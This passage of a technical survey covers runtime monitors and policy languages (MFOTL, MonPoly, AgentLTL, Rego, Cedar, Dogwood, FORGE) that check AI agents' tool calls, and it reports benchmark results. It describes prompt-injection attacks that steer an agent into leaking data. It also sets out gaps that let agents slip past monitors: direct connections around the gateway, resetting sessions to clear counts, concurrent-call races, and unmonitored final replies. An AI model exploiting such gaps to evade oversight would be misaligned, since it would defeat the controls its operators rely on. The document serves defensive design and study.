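The rule now fails at event 7, because the log contains `approve(17, 80)` but no `approve(18, 300)`.

The "metric" part of MFOTL is a time window on each temporal operator. Basin, Krstić and colleagues define this window in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* as a limit on the difference between the timestamps of two events. `once[0,24h] approve(o, a)` therefore requires an approval at most 24 hours old. MFOTL without variables and quantifiers is metric temporal logic, which can state deadlines but cannot connect a payment to its order.

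Windows also make violations of the rule about erasure requests detectable. With `eventually[0,30d]`, the monitor can report a violation once 30 days have passed after a request without an erasure. It still cannot report that the company has permanently satisfied the rule, because a later request might go unanswered. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) shows that both results hold in general for response rules with a deadline.

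Some legal rules can be satisfied by an event either before or after the action they regulate. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial privacy law, restricts what a bank may tell companies outside its group about its customers. One clause lets the bank disclose a customer's non-public information if it has already sent the customer a notice or does so within 30 days. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues translate this clause into a formula that joins the two cases with "or", using `once` for the earlier notice and `eventually[0,30]` for the later one. Variables in the formula require the notice to name the same customer, recipient and type of information as the disclosure. If the bank discloses first, a monitor has to wait up to 30 days before it can report whether the bank broke the rule.

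### What MonPoly takes in and returns

MonPoly is the MFOTL monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used for their replay study. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) lists its three inputs: a list of event names with the types of their values, a formula, and a log with timestamps. MonPoly can read a stored log or a live stream. The formula describes a violation, and MonPoly returns every set of values that makes the formula true, along with the time.

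Their example is a rule against fraud, under which no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars in any 30 days. The log contains these withdrawals:

| Day | Withdrawals in dollars |
|---|---|
| 10 | Alice 6,000 |
| 20 | Bob 300, Dan 300, Charlie 2,000 |
| 30 | Alice 6,000 |
| 60 | Charlie 9,000 |

MonPoly returns one line, which gives day 30, Alice and the sum of 12,000. It does not report Charlie, who withdrew 11,000 dollars in total, because his two withdrawals are 40 days apart.

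The formula includes each withdrawal's position in the log, which an author could easily leave out. MFOTL collects matching values in a set, and a set contains each item only once. Alice's two withdrawals have the same name and amount, so without their positions they would merge into one and give a sum of 6,000. Similarly, if a shop limited total refunds per customer and left out the position, its formula would count repeated refunds of the same amount only once.

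To check rules about the past, MonPoly keeps tables instead of rereading the log. The retrospective by Basin and colleagues works through a rule with the same form as "pay only if someone approved this order in the last 24 hours". In the shop example, the monitor would keep a table of approved orders, each with the time of its latest approval. At every event, it would delete rows older than 24 hours, add any new approval, and then report a violation if the agent is paying an order that isn't in the table.

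This method restricts the formulas that MonPoly accepts. Every future time window must have an end, so MonPoly rejects an `eventually` with no time limit. For a stored log, the rule writer can often add a limit longer than the whole log, but the new formula is not equivalent to the original.

Every table must also be finite, which limits how a formula can use "not". Basin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. A natural first version is:

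`publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)`

To find violations, MonPoly would have to list every pair of a report `r` and a manager `m` where `m` did not approve `r`. Since `m` could be any string of characters, the list never ends. The version that works lists only the reports that no manager approved:

`publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)`

MonPoly's automatic rewriting of unsuitable formulas fails on this one, so the formula's author has to rewrite it. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) uses MonPoly for its range of operators and reports that it can be hard to find out why the tool rejects a formula, although the paper's own simple rules ran without trouble.

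Chowdhury and colleagues report that monitors that must store a finite table for every part of a formula cannot check several privacy requirements in HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Their monitor builds tables where it can and searches the stored log for the rest. On synthetic logs, it ran up to 6.5 times as fast as a monitor that only searches the log for the HIPAA rules, and up to 1.5 times as fast for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley rules.

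MonPoly can also report violations too early at the end of a log. By default, it adds a final moment in the distant future and assumes that nothing happens between the last entry and that moment. If someone published a report the day before the log ended, MonPoly would list it as unapproved even though the managers still had five days to approve it. A command-line option turns this off.

In a study with Google, MonPoly's developers checked more than 26 billion events from two years by splitting the log into parts and running many copies of the program in parallel. Memory can still be a problem for a live monitor, since a rule with an unlimited `once` may require it to store every value it has processed.

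Monitors can contain bugs. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved a monitor correct with a proof assistant, then used that monitor to find discrepancies in the output of monitoring tools. *WhyMon*, a newer tool by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, outputs an explanation of why each combination of values satisfies or violates the formula, and a verified checker can confirm the explanation.

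### From process templates to AgentLTL

Few people who write company rules can write temporal logic. Business-process researchers encountered this problem early, and in 2007 Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst introduced DECLARE, in which an author picks a template and fills in the activities. The "response" template, for example, requires every A to be eventually followed by B, which is the form of the rule about erasure requests. A formula of LTL on finite traces defines each template exactly.

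*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts DECLARE to agents that call tools. Its atoms describe whether the agent called a tool, with which arguments, how often, and in what order. A formula can also range over values found in the trace, such as all order numbers in payment calls. Rule writers can add their own true-or-false functions, such as one that tests whether every name in an answer appeared in a tool's output.

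The built-in atom `Before(approve, pay)` compares only the first approval with the first payment. If the shop logged approvals as tool calls, its log would satisfy this atom because event 3 comes before event 4, and the atom would not check the payment in event 7. A constraint that requires an approval of each paid order would catch that payment. The formal definition also evaluates built-in atoms over the whole trace rather than at a particular event. Taken literally, this makes `eventually` redundant when applied to "the agent called this tool", and rule writers must express order through atoms such as `Before`. AgentLTL records positions but not clock times, so its built-in limits count calls instead of hours.

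#### The compliance score

AgentLTL gives each constraint a weight and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − (weight of the violated constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

Elkoussy and Perez use six kinds of constraint with fixed weights. The table applies one of each to a refund.

| Constraint for the refund | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the refund tool, not the store-credit tool | Branch | 2 |
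| It passes the order number that the customer gave | Argument from the request | 1.5 |
| It looks up the order, gets approval and pays, in that order | Whole sequence | 4 |
| It gets approval before it pays | Pair of calls | 3 |
| It pays exactly once | Number of calls | 3 |
| It pays the exact amount that the look-up returned | Exact arguments | 1 |

The weights total 14.5. An agent that pays before getting approval violates the two constraints on order, so it scores 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52. An agent that follows every step but pays 800 euros instead of 80 scores 1 − 1/14.5, or about 0.93. Elkoussy and Perez chose a low weight for exact arguments so that one early arithmetic mistake would not ruin the score for everything after it. A shop would probably give the 720-euro overpayment more weight. The score measures how closely an agent followed a procedure, so a company that wanted it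 to reflect harm would have to set different weights.

#### Blocking calls

To test the method, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 workflow templates built from patterns such as loops, branches and processing every item on a list. The tools have neutral names and do integer arithmetic, so a program can work out the correct sequence of up to 50 calls and derive the constraints from it. Seven models each did 360 runs per setting. In the baseline setting, the agent worked without interference. In the "block-and-warn" setting, a monitor stopped each call that would break a constraint and told the agent why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Constraints that require something to happen at some point could be checked only after the run ended.

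| Model | Compliance score: baseline → block-and-warn | Correct answers: baseline → block-and-warn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 50.8% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43.3% → 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 55.6% → 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 98.9% → 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94.4% → 71.1% |
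| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 82.8% → 76.7% |

Compliance improved in five of the seven models. Some improvement was likely because the monitor enforced many of the constraints that the score measured. Answer accuracy is a more independent test, and it fell in five of the seven models, although large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the average by about two percentage points. The monitor may have lowered accuracy partly by blocking routes to correct answers. Without a monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence, so it often reached the right answer in ways the constraints did not allow.

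The models repeated a blocked call unchanged only about 2% of the time. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same constraint, pushed compliance below the baseline in three models. Elkoussy and Perez say they cannot yet explain in general when enforcement helps. They also warn that stopping an agent halfway through a real transaction could itself cause harm.

#### Training on the score

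The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 short tasks, then tested it on 39 tasks from two workflow patterns left out of the training set. Correct answers rose by 38 percentage points, from 7.7% to 46.2%, and compliance rose by 17.5 points, from 0.628 to 0.803. On familiar patterns with new tool names, correct answers rose by the same 38 points and compliance by 12.5.

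The compliance score made up half of the reward. A quarter came from giving the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to the reference sequence of calls, so the experiment does not show how much the compliance score contributed. Not every pattern improved. On a simple nested loop, the share of correct answers fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, though on only seven tasks.

In these experiments, a program derived every constraint from a known correct run. A shop has no such run when a customer writes in, so people who know its rules would have to write the constraints. Elkoussy and Perez did not study how often those people would write them incorrectly.

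## Policy languages: Rego, Cedar and Datalog

Policy languages began as a way to decide whether a user or program may take a particular action now, a narrower task than describing whole runs, as temporal logic does. Companies have long used these languages to control access to files and services, and some now use them to control agents' tool calls.

An enforcement point, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It sends a description of the call to a separate program, the policy engine, which returns "allow" or "deny". The enforcement point forwards or blocks the call, and the system logs the decision. The rules are stored outside the agent's code and prompt, so text planted in an email may change which calls the agent proposes but cannot change the rules.

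Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells such a system. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that checks each request against a company's policies and logs every decision. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits. AWS notes that the check applies only to traffic that passes through the gateway. An agent with a direct connection to the payment system could therefore bypass it.

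### Rego

Rego is the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. According to OPA's *Policy Language*, Rego extends Datalog, a database query language, to nested data such as JSON. A Rego rule can read the `input` document, which arrives with the request, and the `data` document, which the operator loads into the engine.

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval only for refunds above 100 euros. In current OPA syntax, the policy could be:

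```
package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "pay_refund"
    input.amount <= 100
}

allow if {
    input.tool == "pay_refund"
    some event in input.history
    event.type == "manager_approval"
    event.order == input.order
    event.amount == input.amount
}
```

The lines inside one pair of braces work like conditions joined by "and". Two rules with the same name work like alternatives joined by "or". To evaluate a rule, OPA looks for values of its variables that make every line true. For event 7 of the shop log, the harness would send this input:

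```
{
  "tool": "pay_refund",
  "order": "18",
  "amount": 300,
  "history": [
    {"type": "manager_approval", "order": "17", "amount": 80}
  ]
}
```

The first `allow` rule fails because 300 is more than 100. For the second, OPA tries each entry in `history` as the value of `event`, but the only entry approves order 17, so this rule fails too. Neither rule gives `allow` a value, so it defaults to `false`. The 80-euro refund in event 4 would pass under the first rule even without an approval. So would three payments of 100 euros on order 18, because the policy doesn't add them up.

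In Rego, a rule is undefined when its conditions fail, and so is a comparison with a missing field. A small change elsewhere can therefore stop a deny rule from blocking anything. Suppose the shop had written `deny if { input.amount > 100; not approved }` and blocked only the calls for which `deny` was true. If a software update renamed the field `amount` to `total`, the comparison would become undefined, `deny` would never be true, and every refund would go out. Under the `allow` policy above, the same update would block every refund, and somebody would soon notice the problem.

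Policy writers can also make mistakes when expressing "no" and "every". To check that Ana has not withdrawn her consent, someone might write `some event in input.history` followed by `event.type != "withdrawn"`. This is true whenever at least one event is not a withdrawal, even if another one is, and OPA's documentation warns against it. The intended condition is `every event in input.history { event.type != "withdrawn" }`. But `every` is also true of an empty list, so the check would pass if the harness sent an empty history.

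#### Where the history comes from

An OPA decision depends only on the input and the loaded data, apart from a few built-in functions, such as one that reads the clock. OPA doesn't carry state from one decision to the next, so the policy above receives its history, such as a refund allowed a minute ago, as a list in the input. This keeps the whole rule in one place, and an auditor with the same input and policy can repeat the decision later.

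The list grows with every step, however. If a session has 1,000 tool calls and each adds one event, the harness will have sent earlier events 499,500 times by the end. If the company also logs every input, the log will contain the same customer's data hundreds of times.

Alternatively, another program can keep the state. It might store the approved amount for each order and load that table into OPA, which would shorten the second rule:

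```
allow if {
    input.tool == "pay_refund"
    data.approved[input.order] == input.amount
}
```

The input now stays short, but part of the rule has moved into the other program. That program determines whether a payment uses up an approval and how soon a new approval reaches the table. An auditor who reads only the Rego policy won't see either choice. If the agent sends two payments at once, OPA may check both before the program has marked the approval as used.

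### Cedar

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language with a more restricted design. Each policy begins with `permit` or `forbid` and names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource. Conditions can follow. A request succeeds only if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds below 500 dollars. The shop's 100-euro limit would look like this, with the gateway's full identifier shortened:

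```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___pay_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

Cedar has no loops or recursive rules, and the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before it. A set of Cedar policies therefore amounts to a fixed combination of conditions on one request. A program can translate that combination into a logical formula and search for requests that satisfy it.

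Suppose someone raises the shop's refund limit from 100 to 500 euros. An analyser can look for a request that the new policy permits and the old one denies, such as a 300-euro refund. If no such request exists, the analyser can prove that the new policy is no more permissive than the old one, which testing a sample of requests could not do. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable policy comparison (a program can always reach an answer) as one reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes.

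AgentCore uses this kind of analysis to flag policies that permit too much, permit too little or contain a condition that can never be true. AWS also offers an open-source toolkit for checking policies, announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. These proofs cover only the policy as written, so they cannot establish that 100 euros is the right limit or that the refund tool counts in euros rather than cents.

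AgentCore can also draft a policy from a description in plain English. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that a newer AWS service, Greenlight, uses a language model to draft policies from material such as written procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules, and a team can see which recorded calls a proposed change would block before accepting it. One early user, the mortgage-audit company LoanLogics, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks. At that scale, omissions may be a bigger problem than conflicts, because checking for conflicts does not reveal rules that the model left out of the draft.

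#### Adding history to Cedar

Like Rego, Cedar needs outside information to check rules about past events. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes small programs called interceptors, which can add information to a request before Cedar evaluates it. An interceptor could look up whether a manager had approved order 18 and add the answer to the request. The shop would then have the same problem as with the table loaded into OPA, because part of its rule would be in the interceptor's code.

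In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about earlier events to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that these conditions rest on a subset of MFOTL. The interpreter evaluates them against the event history, writes the result into the request, and lets Cedar decide. In Dogwood, the shop could permit a refund with this rule:

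```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___pay_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Shop___approve_refund"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.order: context.input.order,
        input.amount: context.input.amount
    }
};
```

This is close to `once[0,24h] approve(o, a)` in MFOTL. The word `response` restricts the match to approval calls that finished successfully. The shop would also need a policy that lets only managers call the approval tool. Otherwise, the agent could approve its own refunds.

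One approval could still cover several payments of the same refund. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a pattern for single-use approvals that permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. In the example, a balance look-up serves as the approval. The rule does not compare account numbers, so looking up one account allows a transfer to another. A shop that copied the pattern would have to add the order number to both halves of the condition.

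Concurrent calls cause a subtler error. In an AWS example that InfoQ retells, an agent starts three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because none has finished when the others are checked. Adding up requests instead would deny the third. The single-use pattern seems to have the same weakness. It has to count completed transfers, because if it counted requests, each transfer would block itself. Two transfers sent together could therefore both rely on one approval.

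According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition in AgentCore covers only events from the current session and looks back at most 24 hours. If Ana consented to marketing last month, the shop would have to fetch that fact from a database. The caller supplies the session ID and can reset every count by starting a new session, so AWS advises against treating limits based on these counts as a defence against a determined caller. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends open sessions, and the replacement sessions start with an empty history. Dogwood cannot yet express a duty to do something eventually, such as erasing Ana's data, though AWS plans to add this.

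Cedar's analysis tools do not work on the temporal conditions that Dogwood adds, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A shop that moved its approval rule into Dogwood could enforce it without writing its own code to track events, but could no longer get a proof that covers every possible request.

### Datalog and FORGE

The rules so far check whether a particular earlier event took place. Others check where the content of an action came from. A planted instruction may pass from a document to a summary, then to a second agent, and then to an email, and nobody knows in advance how many steps the chain will have. Datalog can follow a chain of any length because its rules can be recursive, meaning a rule can refer to the property it defines.

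In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues use Datalog in FORGE, an agent monitor they first presented in February 2026 as a policy compiler. In their running example, an agent must summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to the user, but the document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, and tries to email the attacker.

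FORGE first builds an event graph, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node with an arrow to every later event that directly used it. Nobody can observe which words in a model's context influenced its output, so FORGE treats each output as depending on every message the model received. The attempted email therefore depends on both the vendor's document and the internal file.

FORGE then turns the graph into facts. In the example, the facts are that the vendor's document is untrusted, the internal file is sensitive, and the email would go to an outsider and depends on both files. Other facts can describe the user's identity and role, or the approvals on record.

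The policy applies rules to these facts. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks untrusted input as tainted. The second extends the mark to anything that depends on a tainted event, directly or indirectly. Two similar rules, not shown here, define `HasSecret`. The last rule forbids sending something to an outsider if it is both tainted and secret. The email meets all three conditions, so the rule forbids it, but it would allow an email that drew only on a public document.

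FORGE decides whether to allow a call before the call runs. It holds the email back until the Datalog engine has received every event the email depends on. The engine then derives everything that follows from the facts. If the result includes `Deny`, FORGE blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try a permitted route. If the result includes `Allow` and no `Deny`, the call proceeds. If it includes neither, FORGE applies the operator's chosen default.

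Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. This is the cautious choice for a rule that denies a protected call unless there is an approval, since an approval missing from the facts blocks the call. But under the rule about tainted emails, the email would go out if FORGE failed to record that the vendor's document was untrusted.

#### Results

Palumbo and colleagues tested two FORGE policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, running 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times each. The first policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and blocks disclosures of confidential data to unauthorised recipients. The second policy checks whether the user asked for each individual action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. Every row below also includes AgentDojo's own defence, which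 repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model selects the permitted tools from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the policy on individual actions | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

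The FIDES policy stops most of the useful work because one untrusted message affects everything the agent does afterwards. The policy on individual actions nearly doubles the number of completed tasks and lets through only slightly more attacks. It still lowers the task completion rate by 21 percentage points compared with no added protection, while selecting tools in advance lowers it by about 10 points and leaves an attack rate of 3.1%. A bank might accept the drop in completed tasks under FORGE, but a shop that issues 20-euro refunds might not.

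FORGE produced better results on customer-service tasks. On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the researchers translated the written airline and retail policies into Datalog and ran 164 tasks four times with each of three models. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The largest gain was GPT-5.2's on airline tasks, from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81% on the same tasks. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, the success rate rose by 31.1 percentage points.

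By contrast, blocking calls lowered accuracy for five of the seven models in Elkoussy and Perez's experiments. The tasks may explain the difference. A customer-service agent that grants a forbidden cancellation has failed its task, so blocking the call and explaining why steers it towards the right outcome. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, agents could often get the correct number in a forbidden way, so blocking them could lower accuracy.

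Palumbo and colleagues also tried FORGE on MALADE, a team of agents that reviews evidence on drug safety. An agent may query drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration only after it registers and receives a supervisor's approval. The approval counts only if the same agent obtained it in the same session. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Agents that FORGE blocked usually registered and tried again, which helped raise the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

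The check itself takes little time. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side.

#### What the guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that two assumptions hold. The first, which Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation, is that every action the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect. Agent code that opened its own raw network connection would bypass the monitor. A milder case occurred in the AgentDojo tests, where 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks still succeeded after the researchers stopped counting those whose harmful calls FORGE had blocked. These attacks worked through the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not intercept.

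The second assumption, faithful observation, is that the facts correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people involved. An extra arrow in the event graph can cause an unnecessary block, but a missing one can hide a violation. An arrow could be missing if one piece of code started several tasks at once and FORGE reached a verdict before recording all their messages.

Some facts also require interpreting what a person wrote. One airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for them. FORGE determines whether the customer asked by parsing the conversation, and the parser can get this wrong.

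The guarantee is also relative to the policy, which may be wrong. FORGE uses an ordinary language model to translate written rules into Datalog, and Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation carries no formal guarantee. The model may drop a clause, distort a condition or add a rule that the text doesn't support. They therefore check for a Datalog rule matching each written requirement (coverage) and a written requirement supporting each Datalog rule (faithfulness). Further analysis can find contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, though it can't always give a complete answer when rules are recursive.

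FORGE's Datalog has no built-in support for time or uncertainty, so a rule with a 24-hour limit has to compare timestamps explicitly. Other versions of Datalog support time directly. Mangle's *Temporal Reasoning* describes operators for conditions such as "continuously active for the past 30 days", which resemble the time windows of MFOTL.

### The languages compared

A company can combine these languages, for example by using Cedar for limits on single calls and an MFOTL monitor for deadlines. The table shows what each offers for five common needs.

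| Need | Rego | Cedar | Datalog | MFOTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the current call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| History | Only if the caller or operator supplies it | Only if the caller supplies it; Dogwood adds events from the current session | Yes, over recorded facts; FORGE takes them from its event graph | Built in |
| Time windows | By comparing supplied timestamps | By comparing supplied timestamps; Dogwood adds windows, up to 24 hours in AgentCore | By comparing timestamps; Mangle adds windows | Built in |
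| Recursion | No recursive rules, but a built-in function can follow the links in a graph | No, apart from membership of nested groups | Built in | Not in the standard version |
| Static analysis | Type errors and some conflicts between rules | Comparison of policies over all possible requests, except for Dogwood's temporal conditions | Some contradictions and redundant rules; incomplete for recursive policies | MonPoly checks whether it can monitor a formula; no program can compare every pair of formulas |

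## Which violations a monitor can detect and which it can stop

Whether a monitor can detect a violation depends on the form of the rule. For example, a company can write "the agent eventually replies to every customer" in temporal logic, but no monitor will ever detect an agent breaking this rule. Whether a monitor can prevent a violation also depends on how much control it has over the agent and the systems around it.

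### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A rule is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it does so after finitely many events, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definition in the 1980s. In the form that Basin, Jugé and colleagues use in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), a set P of compliant runs is a safety property if:

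for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i events of σ, followed by any events at all, still give a run outside P.

Researchers call those first i events a bad prefix. "No refund exceeds 200 euros" is a safety property, and events 1 to 7 of the shop log are a bad prefix for it.

A *co-safety property*, conversely, is a rule that every compliant run satisfies after finitely many events. An example is "At some point, the agent tells the customer that it is an AI." Once that message is in the log, the agent has complied, and no later event can change that.

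A *liveness property* is a rule that the agent could still satisfy after any finite log. "Every question eventually gets a reply" is one, because the agent could still answer every outstanding question.

The classes overlap. If Ana asks a question, "the agent eventually replies to her" is both a co-safety and a liveness property. It is co-safety because a reply would satisfy it permanently. It is liveness because, as with the rule about erasure requests, the next event could always be the reply, so no finite period of silence violates it.

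A deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because the log becomes a bad prefix if the time runs out before the agent acts. The monitor still has to detect that the time has passed. Suppose Ana makes a request at 9:00 and the agent must reply within 10 minutes but doesn't. If the monitor runs only when an event arrives, and the next event comes at 11:00, it will report the violation almost two hours late. A regular clock signal prevents this long delay.

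| Rule | Class | Can a monitor find a violation? | Can it find the rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds 200 euros | Safety | Yes | Not while the agent can still act |
| At some point, the agent tells the customer that it is an AI | Co-safety and liveness | Not while the agent can still act | Yes |
| Every question eventually gets a reply | Liveness | Not while the agent can still act | Not while the agent can still act |
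| Every question gets a reply within 10 minutes | Safety | Yes | Not while the agent can still act |

### Rules that never get a verdict

Bollig calls a rule monitorable if, after every finite log, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. The rule `always eventually rechecked`, which requires the agent to keep rechecking a list of known fraudsters for as long as it runs, is not. After any finite log, the agent could still satisfy the rule by continuing to recheck the list or violate it by never rechecking the list again, so no finite log is enough for a verdict. "Every question eventually gets a reply" is not monitorable for the same reason.

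For other rules, a monitor can reach a verdict only on some runs. Bollig's example is `next p or always eventually p`. In the shop, this could mean that the agent either verifies the customer's identity in its second event or keeps verifying it forever. If the second event is a verification, the rule is satisfied at once. Otherwise only `always eventually p` remains, and the monitor will return "not yet decided" forever. Bollig calls a log that has reached this point an ugly prefix. A program can test an LTL formula for monitorability before deployment, although the test may be slow for long formulas.

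A rule can pass the test even if a monitor would miss some violations. For example, "every question eventually gets a reply, and no refund exceeds 200 euros" is monitorable because a 300-euro refund at any time would settle it. But a monitor will never reach a verdict on an agent that pays no large refunds and ignores every customer. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* therefore uses a stricter definition, under which a monitor must detect either every violating run or every compliant one. The combined rule doesn't meet this definition. The shop should split it in two, so that nobody mistakes a working check on refunds for a check on replies.

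### What a monitor can enforce by halting or blocking

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is halt a system that is about to break them. He proved that they are all safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor watches a single run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to other runs.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. It must halt a run that would break the rule if it ended now, even if a later event could have put things right.
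3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many events.

Any rule that meets these conditions has a bad prefix for every violation, which makes it a safety property.

Halting an agent can prevent events but cannot cause them. Schneider's example is a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller who stops working also complies with it. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees delivery, is not a safety property. Similarly, halting the shop's agent can prevent an unapproved refund, but it may also leave Ana without a refund that a manager has approved.

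Monitors for agents usually block one call and let the agent carry on. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate able to allow, block or replace each call before it runs can still enforce only safety properties. If the atoms are reliable, it can enforce "after the user revokes access, send nothing further", but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have complied. In theory, a monitor could enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrived, but a confirmation normally comes only after the payment has gone through.

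Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 AgentDojo attack tasks with and without a gate that relied on a small language model. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in five it succeeded only with the gate. Runs recorded without the gate therefore can't show exactly how many attacks it would prevent.

A violation must also be visible to the monitor. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) points out that a monitor cannot detect violations of a ban on malicious intent, because two agents can take identical actions for different reasons.

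### Events a monitor can observe, suppress or cause

Halting the system also fails to enforce some safety properties. Schneider noticed that a monitor cannot enforce a deadline in seconds this way, because time keeps passing after the system stops. It could enforce a deadline counted in the system's own steps, because a halted system takes no more steps.

Basin and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor whose only power is to prevent events can enforce a rule only if it can prevent the event that completes each violation. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because it can block logins until the time is up, even though it can't prevent the failure. In another, a delivery must follow each request within three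 time units. The monitor can't enforce this rule because a tick of the clock completes the violation, and it can't block the tick.

Later systems can also make events happen. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, an enforcer for MFOTL rules. It can suppress some events and cause others, but can only observe the rest. The table sorts the shop's events into these three groups.

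| Event | The monitor's power | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends Ana a marketing email | Suppress, if the mail tool waits for permission | Block the email if Ana has withdrawn her consent |
| The database deletes Ana's data | Cause, if the database accepts the monitor's commands | Order the deletion if nobody has done it before the deadline |
| Ana withdraws her consent | Observe only | Record the withdrawal and block later marketing |

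The monitor can enforce the consent rule without controlling Ana's decision, because an email would complete the violation, and the monitor can block emails. Suppose the shop must also delete a customer's data within 30 days of her request. The monitor can't prevent the request or stop time from passing, but it can order the deletion just before the deadline. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), Hublet, Lima and colleagues give the general condition that a monitor can enforce "if A happens, B happens" only if it can suppress A or cause B. If an outside mailing company also holds Ana's data and accepts no commands from the monitor, the monitor can report a missed deadline there but cannot prevent it.

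The monitor must also act quickly enough. WhyEnf requires the time between two clock ticks, t, to satisfy

t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E

where δ_S is the longest the system takes to report events and carry out commands, δ_C is the longest a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the longest the enforcer takes to decide. With 200, 100 and 50 milliseconds, the sum is 450 milliseconds, so a clock that ticks once a second is slow enough. A 30-day deadline leaves far more room.

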